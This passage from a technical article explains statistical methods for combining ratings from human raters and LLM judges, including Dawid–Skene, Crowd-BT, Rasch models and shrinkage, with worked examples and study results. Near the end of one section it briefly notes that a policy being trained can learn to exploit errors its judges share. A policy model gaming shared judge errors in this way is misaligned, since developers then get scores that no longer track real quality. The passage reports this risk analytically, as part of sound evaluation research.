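|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | good | good | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 2 | good | good | good | bad | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 3 | good | good | bad | good | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
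| 4 | good | good | bad | bad | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 5 | bad | bad | bad | bad | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 6 | bad | bad | bad | good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 7 | bad | bad | good | bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 8 | bad | bad | good | good | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Outputs 5 to 8 mirror outputs 1 to 4. This keeps π at 0.5 and makes each rater as accurate on good outputs as on bad ones, so one number can describe each rater's reliability.

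The maximization step of round 1 uses the starting probabilities, which add up to 4 good outputs. Ana said "good" to outputs 1 to 4, whose probabilities add up to 3, so her accuracy is 3/4 = 0.75, as is Ben's. Carla said "good" to outputs 1, 2, 7 and 8, whose probabilities add up to 2.5, so her accuracy is 2.5/4 = 0.625, as is Dev's.

**Round 1, expectation.** The raters split evenly on output 4. The probability that it is good and that Ana and Ben are right while the others are wrong is 0.5 × 0.75² × 0.375² = 0.0396. The probability that it is bad and that Ana and Ben are wrong while the others are right is 0.5 × 0.25² × 0.625² = 0.0122. Given these votes, the chance that output 4 is good is therefore 0.0396 / (0.0396 + 0.0122) = 0.76.

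In the maximization step of round 2, Ana's and Ben's accuracies each rise to (0.96 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.76) / 4 = 0.88. Carla's and Dev's each fall to (0.96 + 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.24) / 4 = 0.55.

**Round 2, expectation.** Repeating the calculation for output 4 with the new accuracies gives 0.97.

Majority vote can't settle outputs 4 and 8, but two rounds of EM settle both with 97% confidence. With more rounds, the estimated accuracy approaches 100% for Ana and Ben and 50% for Carla and Dev, because Ana and Ben always agree and the other two match them only half the time. But the table would look the same if Ben had copied all his labels from Ana.

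### How a minority can win the vote

The accuracies determine how much each vote counts. Take raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and suppose the first calls an output good and the other two call it bad. If good and bad outputs are equally common, the votes have these probabilities:

- if the output is good, 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- if the output is bad, 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability of "good" is 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8, so the minority wins.

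The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote, in which a rater with accuracy p has weight ln(p / (1 − p)). The first rater's weight is 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so "good" beats "bad" by 2.20 to 0.81. It would take six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the first one. Over many outputs, a simple majority of these three raters is right 79% of the time, less often than the first rater alone.

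The weight of a lenient rater's vote also depends on whether the vote is "good" or "bad". If the rater in the confusion matrix above says "good", the odds that the output is good rise by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. If the rater says "bad", the odds fall by a factor of ten.

Han and colleagues advise developers who train a classifier on such labels to weight each label by its probability. They call using only the most likely label the worst approach. RE-PO and RGPO, covered in a later section, use reliability estimates in preference training.

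### Swapped labels and too few ratings

Swapping the true labels "good" and "bad" throughout the model and turning every accuracy p into 1 − p leaves the likelihood unchanged. EM can therefore settle on a solution with the labels reversed. The signs of this are estimated accuracies below 50% for most raters, or "good" labels on outputs that nearly everyone rejected. Starting EM from vote shares usually prevents it if most raters do better than chance.

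Han and colleagues rule out the reversed solution by requiring that each rater be more likely to say "good" about a good output than about a bad one. But with this constraint, the model can't represent a rater who has read the scale backwards. A developer who suspects this has happened can drop the constraint and use a few gold items to establish which label is which.

Small samples are a more common problem. As with gold items, 20 ratings are too few for a good estimate of a rater's accuracy, and uncertain labels make the estimate worse. The number of unknowns also grows quickly with the number of categories. Each rater's confusion matrix has two free numbers for good/bad labels and 90 for a ten-point scale.

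Accuracies of exactly 0% or 100% are a warning sign, as are estimates that change a lot when the developer refits the model on a random half of the outputs. Grouping scores into fewer categories helps, as does shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate toward the average. In the hand-worked example, the four raters' final accuracies average 75%. Adding ten imaginary ratings at that accuracy to Ana's eight real ones would lower her estimate from 100% to 86%, if the inferred labels stayed the same.

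Poor raters make the problem worse because their agreement contains little information about their reliability. In the three-rater example, raters 2 and 3 agreed on 52% of outputs, when chance alone would produce 50%. With 1,000 outputs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the developer could hardly tell whether these raters were slightly reliable or guessing.

### Outputs of unequal difficulty

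Some outputs are hard to judge, and raters tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Suppose three raters are each right on 95% of easy outputs and 55% of hard ones, and half of the outputs are hard. Each rater is then right 75% of the time overall. Because they are often right together on easy outputs, each pair agrees on 70.5% of outputs, and the agreement formula gives an estimated accuracy of 82%. If their errors were independent at that accuracy, all three would be wrong together on 0.6% of outputs, but the actual rate is 4.6%.

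The developer can check for this problem by comparing the real ratings with artificial ones generated from the fitted model. If the real data contain many more unanimous votes than the artificial data, the independence assumption has probably failed. The check needs at least four raters per output, because with three raters and two categories the model has enough free parameters to fit almost any pattern.

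Han and colleagues used checks of this kind on dental X-rays rated by five dentists and on sentence pairs rated by crowd workers. They conclude that Dawid–Skene fails to capture how real ratings are distributed. Their own model gives each item three more numbers:

P(correct) = λ + (1 − λ) · logistic(δ · (α − β))

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), α is the rater's ability, β is the item's difficulty, δ is how sharply the item separates able raters from weak ones, and λ is the chance of guessing correctly. With λ = 0 and δ = 1, a rater who is right 80% of the time on an item of average difficulty (β = 0) has α = 1.39. That rater is right 50% of the time when β = 1.39 and 94% when β = −1.39.

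This keeps hard items from lowering raters' estimated reliability. But the developer has to estimate three numbers for an output that may have only three ratings, so the results depend heavily on assumptions about typical values. The change also doesn't help when raters share a preference unrelated to difficulty.

### Raters who share errors

Shared errors are the most serious failure because they can make the worst raters look like the best. Suppose an accurate outsider is right 90% of the time, and two copies of one LLM judge are right 70% of the time and always give the same label. Each copy agrees with the outsider on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of outputs, so m is 0.32 for those pairs and 1 for the two copies. The agreement formula gives

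- for each copy, e² = 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1, an accuracy of 100%
- for the outsider, e² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 1, so e = 0.32, an accuracy of 66%

Dawid–Skene produces the same estimates. It then gives the outsider's labels no weight and treats the copies' labels as certain, although they are wrong 30% of the time. Adding more copies doesn't change the result, because the first two already have perfect estimated accuracy.

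Even when every rater's true accuracy is known, treating dependent raters as independent can produce the wrong label. Suppose nine copies of a judge with an accuracy of 0.6 call an output bad, and an outsider with an accuracy of 0.9 calls it good. If the nine votes count separately, "bad" wins by 3.65 to 2.20 in log-odds and has a probability of 81%. But the copies add no information, so they should count as one vote, which makes "good" the winner by 2.20 to 0.41, with a probability of 86%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case with only three raters in which the independence assumption gives the wrong label with near certainty, despite using the correct accuracy for each rater.

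The fitted model does not reveal this error, because the copies' agreement raises their estimated accuracy. One sign of the problem is that the raters with the highest estimates all use the same underlying model or prompt. Another is that the outsider's estimate rises sharply when the developer removes all but one of the copies. Gold items are the most direct test. A judge that is right 70% of the time has a 3% chance of getting ten out of ten, so even ten gold items would probably disprove an estimate of 100%.

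### Evidence that LLM judges err together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors in a panel of nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as the correct answer.

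For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.391. By the previous section's formula for raters who share errors, the nine judges were worth only

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes

At a correlation of 0.391, no number of judges can be worth more than 2.6 votes, and the first five already provide 1.96.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. If the judges had made independent errors at the same rates, it would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

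Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. It was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 on average for models from different ones. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Some of this correlation may come from the answer key. If most people chose a debatable label for an ambiguous sentence pair, nine judges who reasonably disagreed with it would all count as wrong. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of answer comparisons with fixed correct choices. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, by an estimate that treats the annotators as interchangeable.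 Newer judges may differ, and none of these tasks involved scoring long open-ended answers.

Large panels make many mistakes on other tasks too. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) reports that the majority of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users had chosen between two answers, and on 23% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Dawid–Skene's probabilities partly identified the items the majority was likely to get wrong. Among the half of items where the model was most certain, the majority was wrong on 22% of the Arena comparisons and 9% of the exam questions.

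Ba and colleagues reduced these figures to 20% and 6% by adding other warning signs, such as a mismatch between a judge's stated confidence and what the other judges' answers would predict. On some benchmarks, they also checked whether swapping the order of the answers changed the verdicts. Such signs can help a developer decide which outputs to send to a person even when the judges agree.

### Crowd-BT for pairwise comparisons

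Dawid–Skene can handle comparisons by treating "A is better" and "B is better" as labels, but it then ignores the connections between them. If A beats B and B beats C, A should usually beat C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined rater reliability with the Bradley–Terry model in a method called Crowd-BT. With r(A) as the hidden value of answer A, the chance that rater k prefers A to B is

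η_k · logistic(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η_k) · logistic(r(B) − r(A))

η_k is the chance that rater k reports the true preference. At η_k = 1 the formula is ordinary Bradley–Terry, and at η_k = 0.5 the rater's choices have no effect on the ranking. At η_k = 0 the rater always reports the opposite of the true preference, so the model can use those choices by reversing them.

In a simulation with 100 objects and 4,000 comparisons, Chen and colleagues varied the annotators' average quality and measured the share of object pairs that each method put in the right order:

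| Average η | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, assuming at first that everyone is perfect | Crowd-BT, starting from five gold pairs per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

In the last row, where most annotators were wrong more often than right, Crowd-BT produced an almost completely reversed ranking. This is the same failure as swapped labels in Dawid–Skene. Five gold pairs per annotator were enough to prevent the reversal.

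The gain on real data was smaller. The researchers asked 624 annotators which of two passages was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. At the best setting for each method, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for Bradley–Terry and 67.0% for taking a majority vote on each pair first. The annotators were mostly good, which left little to correct. They also averaged only about 20 comparisons each, so it isn't surprising that Crowd-BT rated about half of them as perfect.

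### Judges with different sharpness

Crowd-BT assumes that a rater reverses some choices however obvious the answer is. LLM judges may be more likely to miss small differences and notice large ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, therefore give each judge a sharpness γ:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = logistic(γ_k · (r(A) − r(B)))

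The factor γ is the rater-specific β from the first section, but here the model estimates it together with the answers' values. When two answers are one point apart, a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.8 picks the better one 64% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. When the gap is six points, the Crowd-BT rater picks the better answer 80% of the time and the judge 95%.

Doubling every γ and halving every r leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a judge's γ is meaningful only relative to the other judges' values. It also measures how consistently a judge follows the ranking the panel itself produced. If most judges prefer long answers, the one that prefers them most consistently gets the highest γ.

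Ignoring differences in sharpness can make extra data misleading. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, ordinary Bradley–Terry gave biased scores when judges differed in sharpness, and more comparisons narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong values. As the data grew, the 95% intervals contained the true score less and less often. Coverage for the judge-aware version stayed close to 95%, but the simulated judges followed its assumptions exactly. The judge-aware version also agreed better with human preferences on several public benchmarks.

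A single sharpness value, γ, can't describe a judge who is an expert on one subject. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine three answers to a coding question: A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert ranks A first, while two generalists rank B first. Pooling their choices gives A only a 31% chance of beating B, and collecting more comparisons makes that wrong result look more certain. Weighting the judges by γ doesn't correct the result because all three are equally sharp.

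Yu and colleagues add a term for each judge's systematic disagreement with the consensus on certain kinds of answer. On four real datasets, their model predicted judges' choices better than pooled and sharpness-only models, especially for answers of nearly equal quality. In the coding example, B still ranks first in the consensus. The model can identify that the expert disagrees consistently, but the developer has to decide whether the expert should prevail.

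### Models of dependence between judges

Other models are designed to separate judges' agreement on correct answers from their shared mistakes. One approach adds a number for each pair of judges that measures how strongly their votes are linked. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that if these links are equally strong for good and bad outputs, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the links.

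If the dependence between judges' votes varies with the true label, how much the judges agree is evidence about that label. In an extreme case, each judge says "good" half the time whatever the output, but the judges agree much more on good outputs than on bad ones. Dawid–Skene cannot use these votes to tell good outputs from bad, while a rule that measures agreement becomes almost perfect as the panel grows. In tests with six LLM judges on relevance, toxicity and summarization, models that account for dependence between judges did better than the classical methods.

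*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on true quality and on hidden shared influences, such as a preference for long answers. Its method looks for patterns in how the scores vary together and usually treats the strongest shared pattern as quality. On a set of reviews of research papers, one of the other patterns it found correlated with review length (0.49). The choice of pattern is the method's weak point, because it may mistake length for quality if the whole panel cares more about length than about quality. The paper suggests using a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

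### Comparison with majority vote on real data

Dawid–Skene can be more accurate than majority vote when the raters are human and their mistakes are fairly independent. On a standard set of sentence pairs labelled by crowd workers, it got about 93% of the labels right, three percentage points more than majority vote.

The results for LLM judges are much less consistent. Zhao, Shin and colleagues compared several methods on panels of 11 to 20 fairly small models. In the table, GLAD is an older method that also models item difficulty, and the last two columns are two versions of CARE.

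| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 69.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.7% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
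| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid–Skene scored 10.5 points higher than majority vote on summaries but 15 points lower on both PKU tasks. A group of judges with the same bias could explain the lower scores, though the paper doesn't test this. CARE-Tensor beat majority vote on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD lost to it on three, so guessing which version to use would be risky for developers without reliable labels of their own.

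Kohli found much smaller differences. On the main sentence task, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% and majority vote scored 72.0%. Their respective scores were 77.6% and 77.7% on one other task, 89.5% and 88.7% on another, and 92.7% for both on RewardBench. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy changed almost nothing, because the nine judges' accuracies on the main task ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their weights were too similar to overturn many majorities. Weights based on the correlations between errors closed a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench, but did worse than majority vote on another task.

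The best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three of the four tasks and came within 0.2 points of it on the fourth. Kohli could identify that judge only because the correct answers were known. A developer can do the same with outputs that have trusted labels. In this study, about 200 such outputs were enough for a stable estimate of how many votes the panel was worth.

None of these tests involved training a policy. Gupta and Joshi list the value of correlation-aware methods as an open disagreement, since CARE helped in one study but similar corrections closed little of the gap in Kohli's. A policy can learn to exploit errors that judges share, so a panel may count for even fewer independent votes during training than on a fixed set of outputs.

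## Measuring and correcting leniency in numerical scores

Dawid–Skene needs 90 numbers to describe one rater on a ten-point scale because it treats the scores as unrelated labels. Models for numerical scores take into account that a 7 lies between a 6 and an 8, so they need only a few numbers per rater, such as the leniency b and the scale use a from the basic model. A developer who knows both can correct a score by subtracting b and dividing by a. Estimating them is harder, because a rater's high scores may come from leniency or from good outputs.

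### Subtracting each rater's average

The simplest correction subtracts a rater's average score from each of that rater's scores. Z-scoring also divides by the standard deviation of the rater's scores, so every rater ends up with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Riley and colleagues explain that translation researchers use z-scoring because their scores count errors, so harsh raters give the largest numbers and can dominate an average.

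Both corrections assume that all raters saw equally good outputs. The professional translation raters in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) nearly met this assumption, because each scored the same number of passages from every translation system. Their average scores still differed from the overall mean by up to 20% for English–German and 30% for Chinese–English. Most of that difference probably came from the raters, since each scored such a balanced mix of outputs.

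Subtracting each rater's average score fails when one rater gets better outputs. Suppose Ana rates answers from an old version of the policy, whose true quality averages −1, and Ben rates answers from an improved version, whose true quality averages +1. Neither is lenient. Subtracting their averages adds 1 to all of Ana's scores and takes 1 from all of Ben's. An answer that Ana scored 0 now has a 1, while a better answer that Ben scored 1.5 now has a 0.5. A filter would keep the worse answer because the correction treated the new policy's improvement as Ben's leniency.

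Linkage, where raters score some of the same outputs, separates leniency from output quality. If Ben's average is 2 points higher than Ana's overall but only 0.1 higher on the outputs both have scored, the other 1.9 points come from differences in the outputs they were given. For a whole pool of raters, a least-squares fit estimates a quality q for each output and a leniency b for each rater, choosing the values that bring q + b closest to the observed scores.

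Like the division in GRPO, z-scoring hides how noisy each rater is. In the earlier worked example, it gives scores from the erratic raters (σ = 2) the same spread as scores from the careful raters (σ = 0.5), so the over-representation ratio among top scores is 1 at every cut-off. But a z-score of 2.5 implies an expected true quality of 2.2 if it comes from a careful rater and only 1.1 if it comes from an erratic one.

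### The many-facet Rasch model

Examination boards have long had to deal with severe examiners. Many of them use a model that builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published his original version in 1960. John Linacre's 1989 extension, the many-facet Rasch model, adds a term for the rater. It describes how likely a rater is to give a score of k instead of k − 1:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

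The left side is the log-odds of the higher score. The terms on the right are:

- θ_n, the quality of output n, which plays the part of q
- δ_i, how hard it is to score well on criterion i, such as accuracy or style
- ρ_j, the severity of rater j, which is positive for a severe rater and so has the opposite sign to b
- τ_jk, the threshold that rater j applies between scores k − 1 and k

If an ordinary rater is equally likely to give an output a 3 or a 4, a rater whose severity is one unit higher will choose the 4 over the 3 only 27% of the time.

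The thresholds separate severity from a preference for middle scores. The table compares three imaginary raters on a five-point scale. The ordinary and severe raters have thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the severe rater has ρ = 1. The third rater has ρ = 0 but thresholds twice as far apart, so an output must be much better to earn a 5 and much worse to earn a 1.

| Rater | Chance of giving a good output (θ = 2) a 5 | Average score, good output | Average score, weak output (θ = −2) |
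|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Severe | 26% | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Prefers middle scores | 21% | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The last two raters give almost the same scores to good outputs, but the severe rater scores weak outputs lower than the ordinary rater does, while the other rater scores them higher. Adding half a point to both raters' scores would therefore make the other rater's scores for weak outputs too high.

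Software estimates all the terms together by finding the values that make the observed scores most probable. Only differences between them matter, so the developer usually sets the average severity to zero. The raters also need enough linkage for the model to compare them. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so moving from 4 to 5 can take a larger increase in quality than moving from 3 to 4.

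The Rasch model has no equivalent of σ for each rater. An erratic rater shows up only afterwards, when many of that rater's scores lie far from the model's predictions. The graded response model, an alternative, includes a term for this:

P(score of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here β_k is the quality at which a rater has an even chance of giving a score of at least k, and α is how sharply the rater distinguishes quality around that level. For an output one unit above β_k, the chance is 88% if α = 2 and 62% if α = 0.5. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this model to test LLM judges. It estimates a separate α and set of β values for each version of a judge's prompt, such as a paraphrase or one with a typo, to see whether all the versions measure the same quality.

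### Correcting OpenAI's summary ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the many-facet Rasch model to ratings from OpenAI's 2020 research on training summarization models with human feedback. The dataset contains 6,312 ratings by 15 trained raters, who scored summaries of 639 news articles on 1-to-7 scales for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a rule that copies an article's first three sentences.

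On the 371 summaries scored by at least two raters, weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for factual accuracy. On accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time but were more than a point apart 22.6% of the time. The kappas are low partly because most raters gave so many 7s, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

Most raters had an estimated severity near zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also had widely spaced thresholds, which indicate a preference for middle scores.

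Correcting for the raters changed the ranking of the systems. By raw average, T5 was the best language model, followed by a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human-written news summaries and a model of the same size that OpenAI had trained on human feedback with PPO. A statistical model without rater terms moved the PPO model up to second. Adding rater terms put the PPO model and a smaller PPO model in the top two places, ahead of every other language model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the larger PPO model had been scored by severe raters who preferred middle scores, particularly rater 10.

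The new ranking needs more support. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, and removing severity should have changed the order very little. But the researchers could not estimate a model with a term for the system, so they fitted a separate model to each one. A rater's estimated severity then varied from system to system, and these estimates are comparable only if the models share a zero point. A rater who seems severe towards one system may also think its summaries are bad, in which case the correction would remove a real judgement.

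Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. They also suggest using the estimates to find raters who need retraining, a use that doesn't depend on the new ranking. Their proposed rule flags the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure, so in a large pool it will flag some people even if everyone rates well.

### Shrinking a rater's estimated leniency

Some of the estimates in that study rested on few ratings, and a developer who corrects scores by a noisy estimate of leniency adds that noise to the scores. Shrinkage limits the damage by applying only part of the correction:

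correction = observed difference × v / (v + σ²/n)

Here v is the variance of true leniency between raters, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one rating, and n is the number of ratings. Suppose v is 0.25, σ is 1.5, and a rater's five ratings average 1.0 point higher than other raters' scores. The noise in the rater's average has a variance of 2.25/5 = 0.45, so the correction is 1.0 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45), or about 0.36 points.

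| Ratings so far | Points to subtract from the rater's scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.92 |

With five ratings per rater, subtracting the full difference is worse than making no correction. The average squared error in leniency across the pool is 0.25 with no correction, 0.45 with the full correction and 0.16 with shrinkage. With 100 ratings per rater, the full correction and shrinkage give almost the same result.

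The developer can estimate v from the same data. If the observed variance between raters with five ratings each is 0.70, and noise accounts for 0.45, the remaining 0.25 is v. Shrinkage treats every rater as a typical member of the pool, so it corrects too little for a rater who really is unusual but has given few ratings.

### PEBS

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to both leniency and scale use. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical Bayes" means that the data determine how strongly to shrink. The method has four steps:

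1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts the rater's scores from the reward model's output. The slope is the rater's a and the offset is the rater's b.
3. Estimate how much slopes and offsets truly vary between raters by subtracting the variance that noise would produce. If the result is negative, use zero.
4. Move each rater's slope and offset toward the pool's average, using the same kind of weight as in the formula above.

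The correction uses the reward model's values in place of true quality, so errors in those values affect the correction. A rater's slope is also hard to estimate if the reward model gave similar values to all the outputs that rater scored, and the method shrinks such slopes more.

Raj tested how well the method predicted scores it had not seen from 1,394 people in PRISM, who rated answers on a 100-point scale.

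| Method | Typical prediction error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Reward model without correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS lowered the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for all raters. Most of the gain came from correcting leniency, since shrinking only the offsets lowered the error by 7.46% and shrinking only the slopes lowered it by 0.74%. On whole conversations it had not seen, PEBS lowered the error by 5.88%, while a rival method that groups users by learned types lowered it by 8.13%. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters.

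Raj estimates that raters' leniency offsets in PRISM have a standard deviation of about 11 points, while the scatter that remains in a single score is about 23 points. Correcting for leniency therefore leaves most of the disagreement in place, though some of what remains is honest difference in taste or error in the reward model.

With about three ratings per rater, PEBS did worse than a common line for all raters, but with five or more it did better. Separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per rater to match the common line. In theory, shrinkage should not do harm even with three ratings, but this assumes that the developer knows the variances and that errors are normally distributed. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given at least five ratings.

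PEBS also failed on some reward models. Raj trained four to predict coherence scores in HelpSteer2. PEBS cut the error by 42% with Phi-3-medium-14B, but raised it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. In both failures, the reward model's predictions were bunched around one or two values, leaving little variation to fit a line to. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Raj treated five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if each were a rater. The test is therefore better evidence about when the fitting fails than about how people differ.

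### What a linear correction cannot change

Raj proves that a linear correction with a positive slope never changes the order of answers within one rater's list, because multiplying two values by the same positive number and adding the same constant keeps the higher one higher. PEBS therefore picked the preferred answer in 68.34% of pairs, as often as the common line did. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and it was close to zero.

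If the same rater scores all the outputs for a prompt, correcting that rater's a and b can't improve best-of-n selection, however accurate the estimates are. The correction matters when a pipeline compares scores from different raters, averages them, applies one cut-off to all of them or uses the size of the gaps between scores.

Raj also ran two small training tests. In one, a Qwen policy trained with PPO on uncorrected rewards collapsed once it had moved a certain distance from its starting point, while a policy trained on corrected rewards did not. In the other, Raj used corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new policies on them with DPO. Accuracy at predicting the choices of people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points in a single run with a Llama model, and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs with a Mistral model. The order-preserving proof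 does not rule out such gains, because relabelling changes the training data. The second test did not measure whether the policies also wrote better answers.

### Peer review, where each rater gives few scores

Scientific conferences have the same problem, and it is harder to solve there because a reviewer may score only three papers. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) quotes a 1991 article that calls the harshest reviewers "assassins" and the most generous "zealots". It also quotes John Langford, a programme chair of the ICML 2012 conference, who reported that his team had tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

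A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, reviewers are careful (σ = 0.5) and each scores n randomly assigned papers. Subtracting each reviewer's average makes scores follow quality more closely only if leniency has a variance above

1.25 / (n − 1)

When each reviewer scores three papers, normalizing does more harm than good if the variance in leniency is below 0.625 (a standard deviation of 0.79), because a reviewer who happens to get three good papers looks lenient. With a leniency variance of 0.25, as in the shrinkage example, each reviewer would have to score more than six papers for normalizing to help.

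Ding and colleagues simulated a conference with 100 papers, 100 reviewers and three reviews per paper. Z-scoring each reviewer's three scores ranked the papers much more accurately than averaging the raw scores. This doesn't contradict Langford's experience, because the simulated reviewers may have differed from each other more than real ones do. In the simulation, leniency had a variance of 0.5, and the parameter for scale use, a, was below 0.11 for about one in ten reviewers and above 2.3 for another one in ten.

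When the simulated conference knew each reviewer's a and b in advance, for example from earlier conferences, the remaining error was several times smaller. It then estimated a paper's quality as

Σ a(s − b) / Σ a²

where the sums run over the paper's reviewers. This formula undoes each reviewer's leniency and gives less weight to those who barely use the scale. A developer whose raters stay for months can build up such a record, which conferences rarely have.

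Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, estimated reviewers' habits and papers' quality together by minimizing squared errors. They simulated 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers, with five papers per reviewer, and measured what share of the true top 10% of papers each method selected. With noisy reviewers, averaging raw scores selected 39%, two older calibration methods selected 69% and 72%, and the new method selected 80%.

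The gain almost disappeared on real data. The researchers used grades that students in an algorithms course at the University of Hamburg had given each other's homework, and treated the teaching assistants' average grade as the true quality. When choosing the best half of the submissions, the plain average was right 80.9% of the time and the new method 82.2%. Both older methods and a version of the new method that allowed reviewers to have curved scales did slightly worse than the plain average. The students may have differed less than the simulated reviewers, and some may have graded strategically.

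Tan and colleagues also prove how much overlap the estimates need. Without noise, one shared output can link two raters who differ only in leniency. If they also differ in scale use, each link needs two shared outputs of different quality, because one point cannot determine a straight line. The link can also be between two groups of raters, in which case no single pair of raters needs to have scored both outputs. With noisy ratings, a developer needs many more than two shared outputs.

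### Rasch studies of LLM judges

An LLM judge can score thousands of outputs in a day, so a developer can measure its average severity precisely. Studies from 2026 show how much correcting for severity helps and when a single number per judge is too simple a correction.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, 2026) combine the Rasch model for scores with a Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. In simulations with 30 language models, they tested this combined model against plain averages under six ways of choosing which language models to compare. When some language models appeared far more often than others or met only certain opponents, the ranking from plain averages stopped improving well short of the correct one, even with the largest samples, while the combined model's ranking got much closer.

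Katoch and colleagues also fitted their model to MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with ratings by GPT-4. The corrected and uncorrected rankings disagreed on about one pair of models in ten. GPT-4 favoured models from its own developer by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even choice into a 60% preference. They report no severity estimate for MT-Bench, so their evidence for correcting severity comes from the simulations.

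Sunkavalli tested corrections on real essay scores, estimating each judge's severity from essays that people had also scored. Averaged over the judges, the typical error on a 1,000-point scale was 191 points without correction. Subtracting a constant estimated from ten essays reduced it to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Correcting for scale use as well brought it to 154, which was not clearly better. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted chance patterns in the 100 essays.

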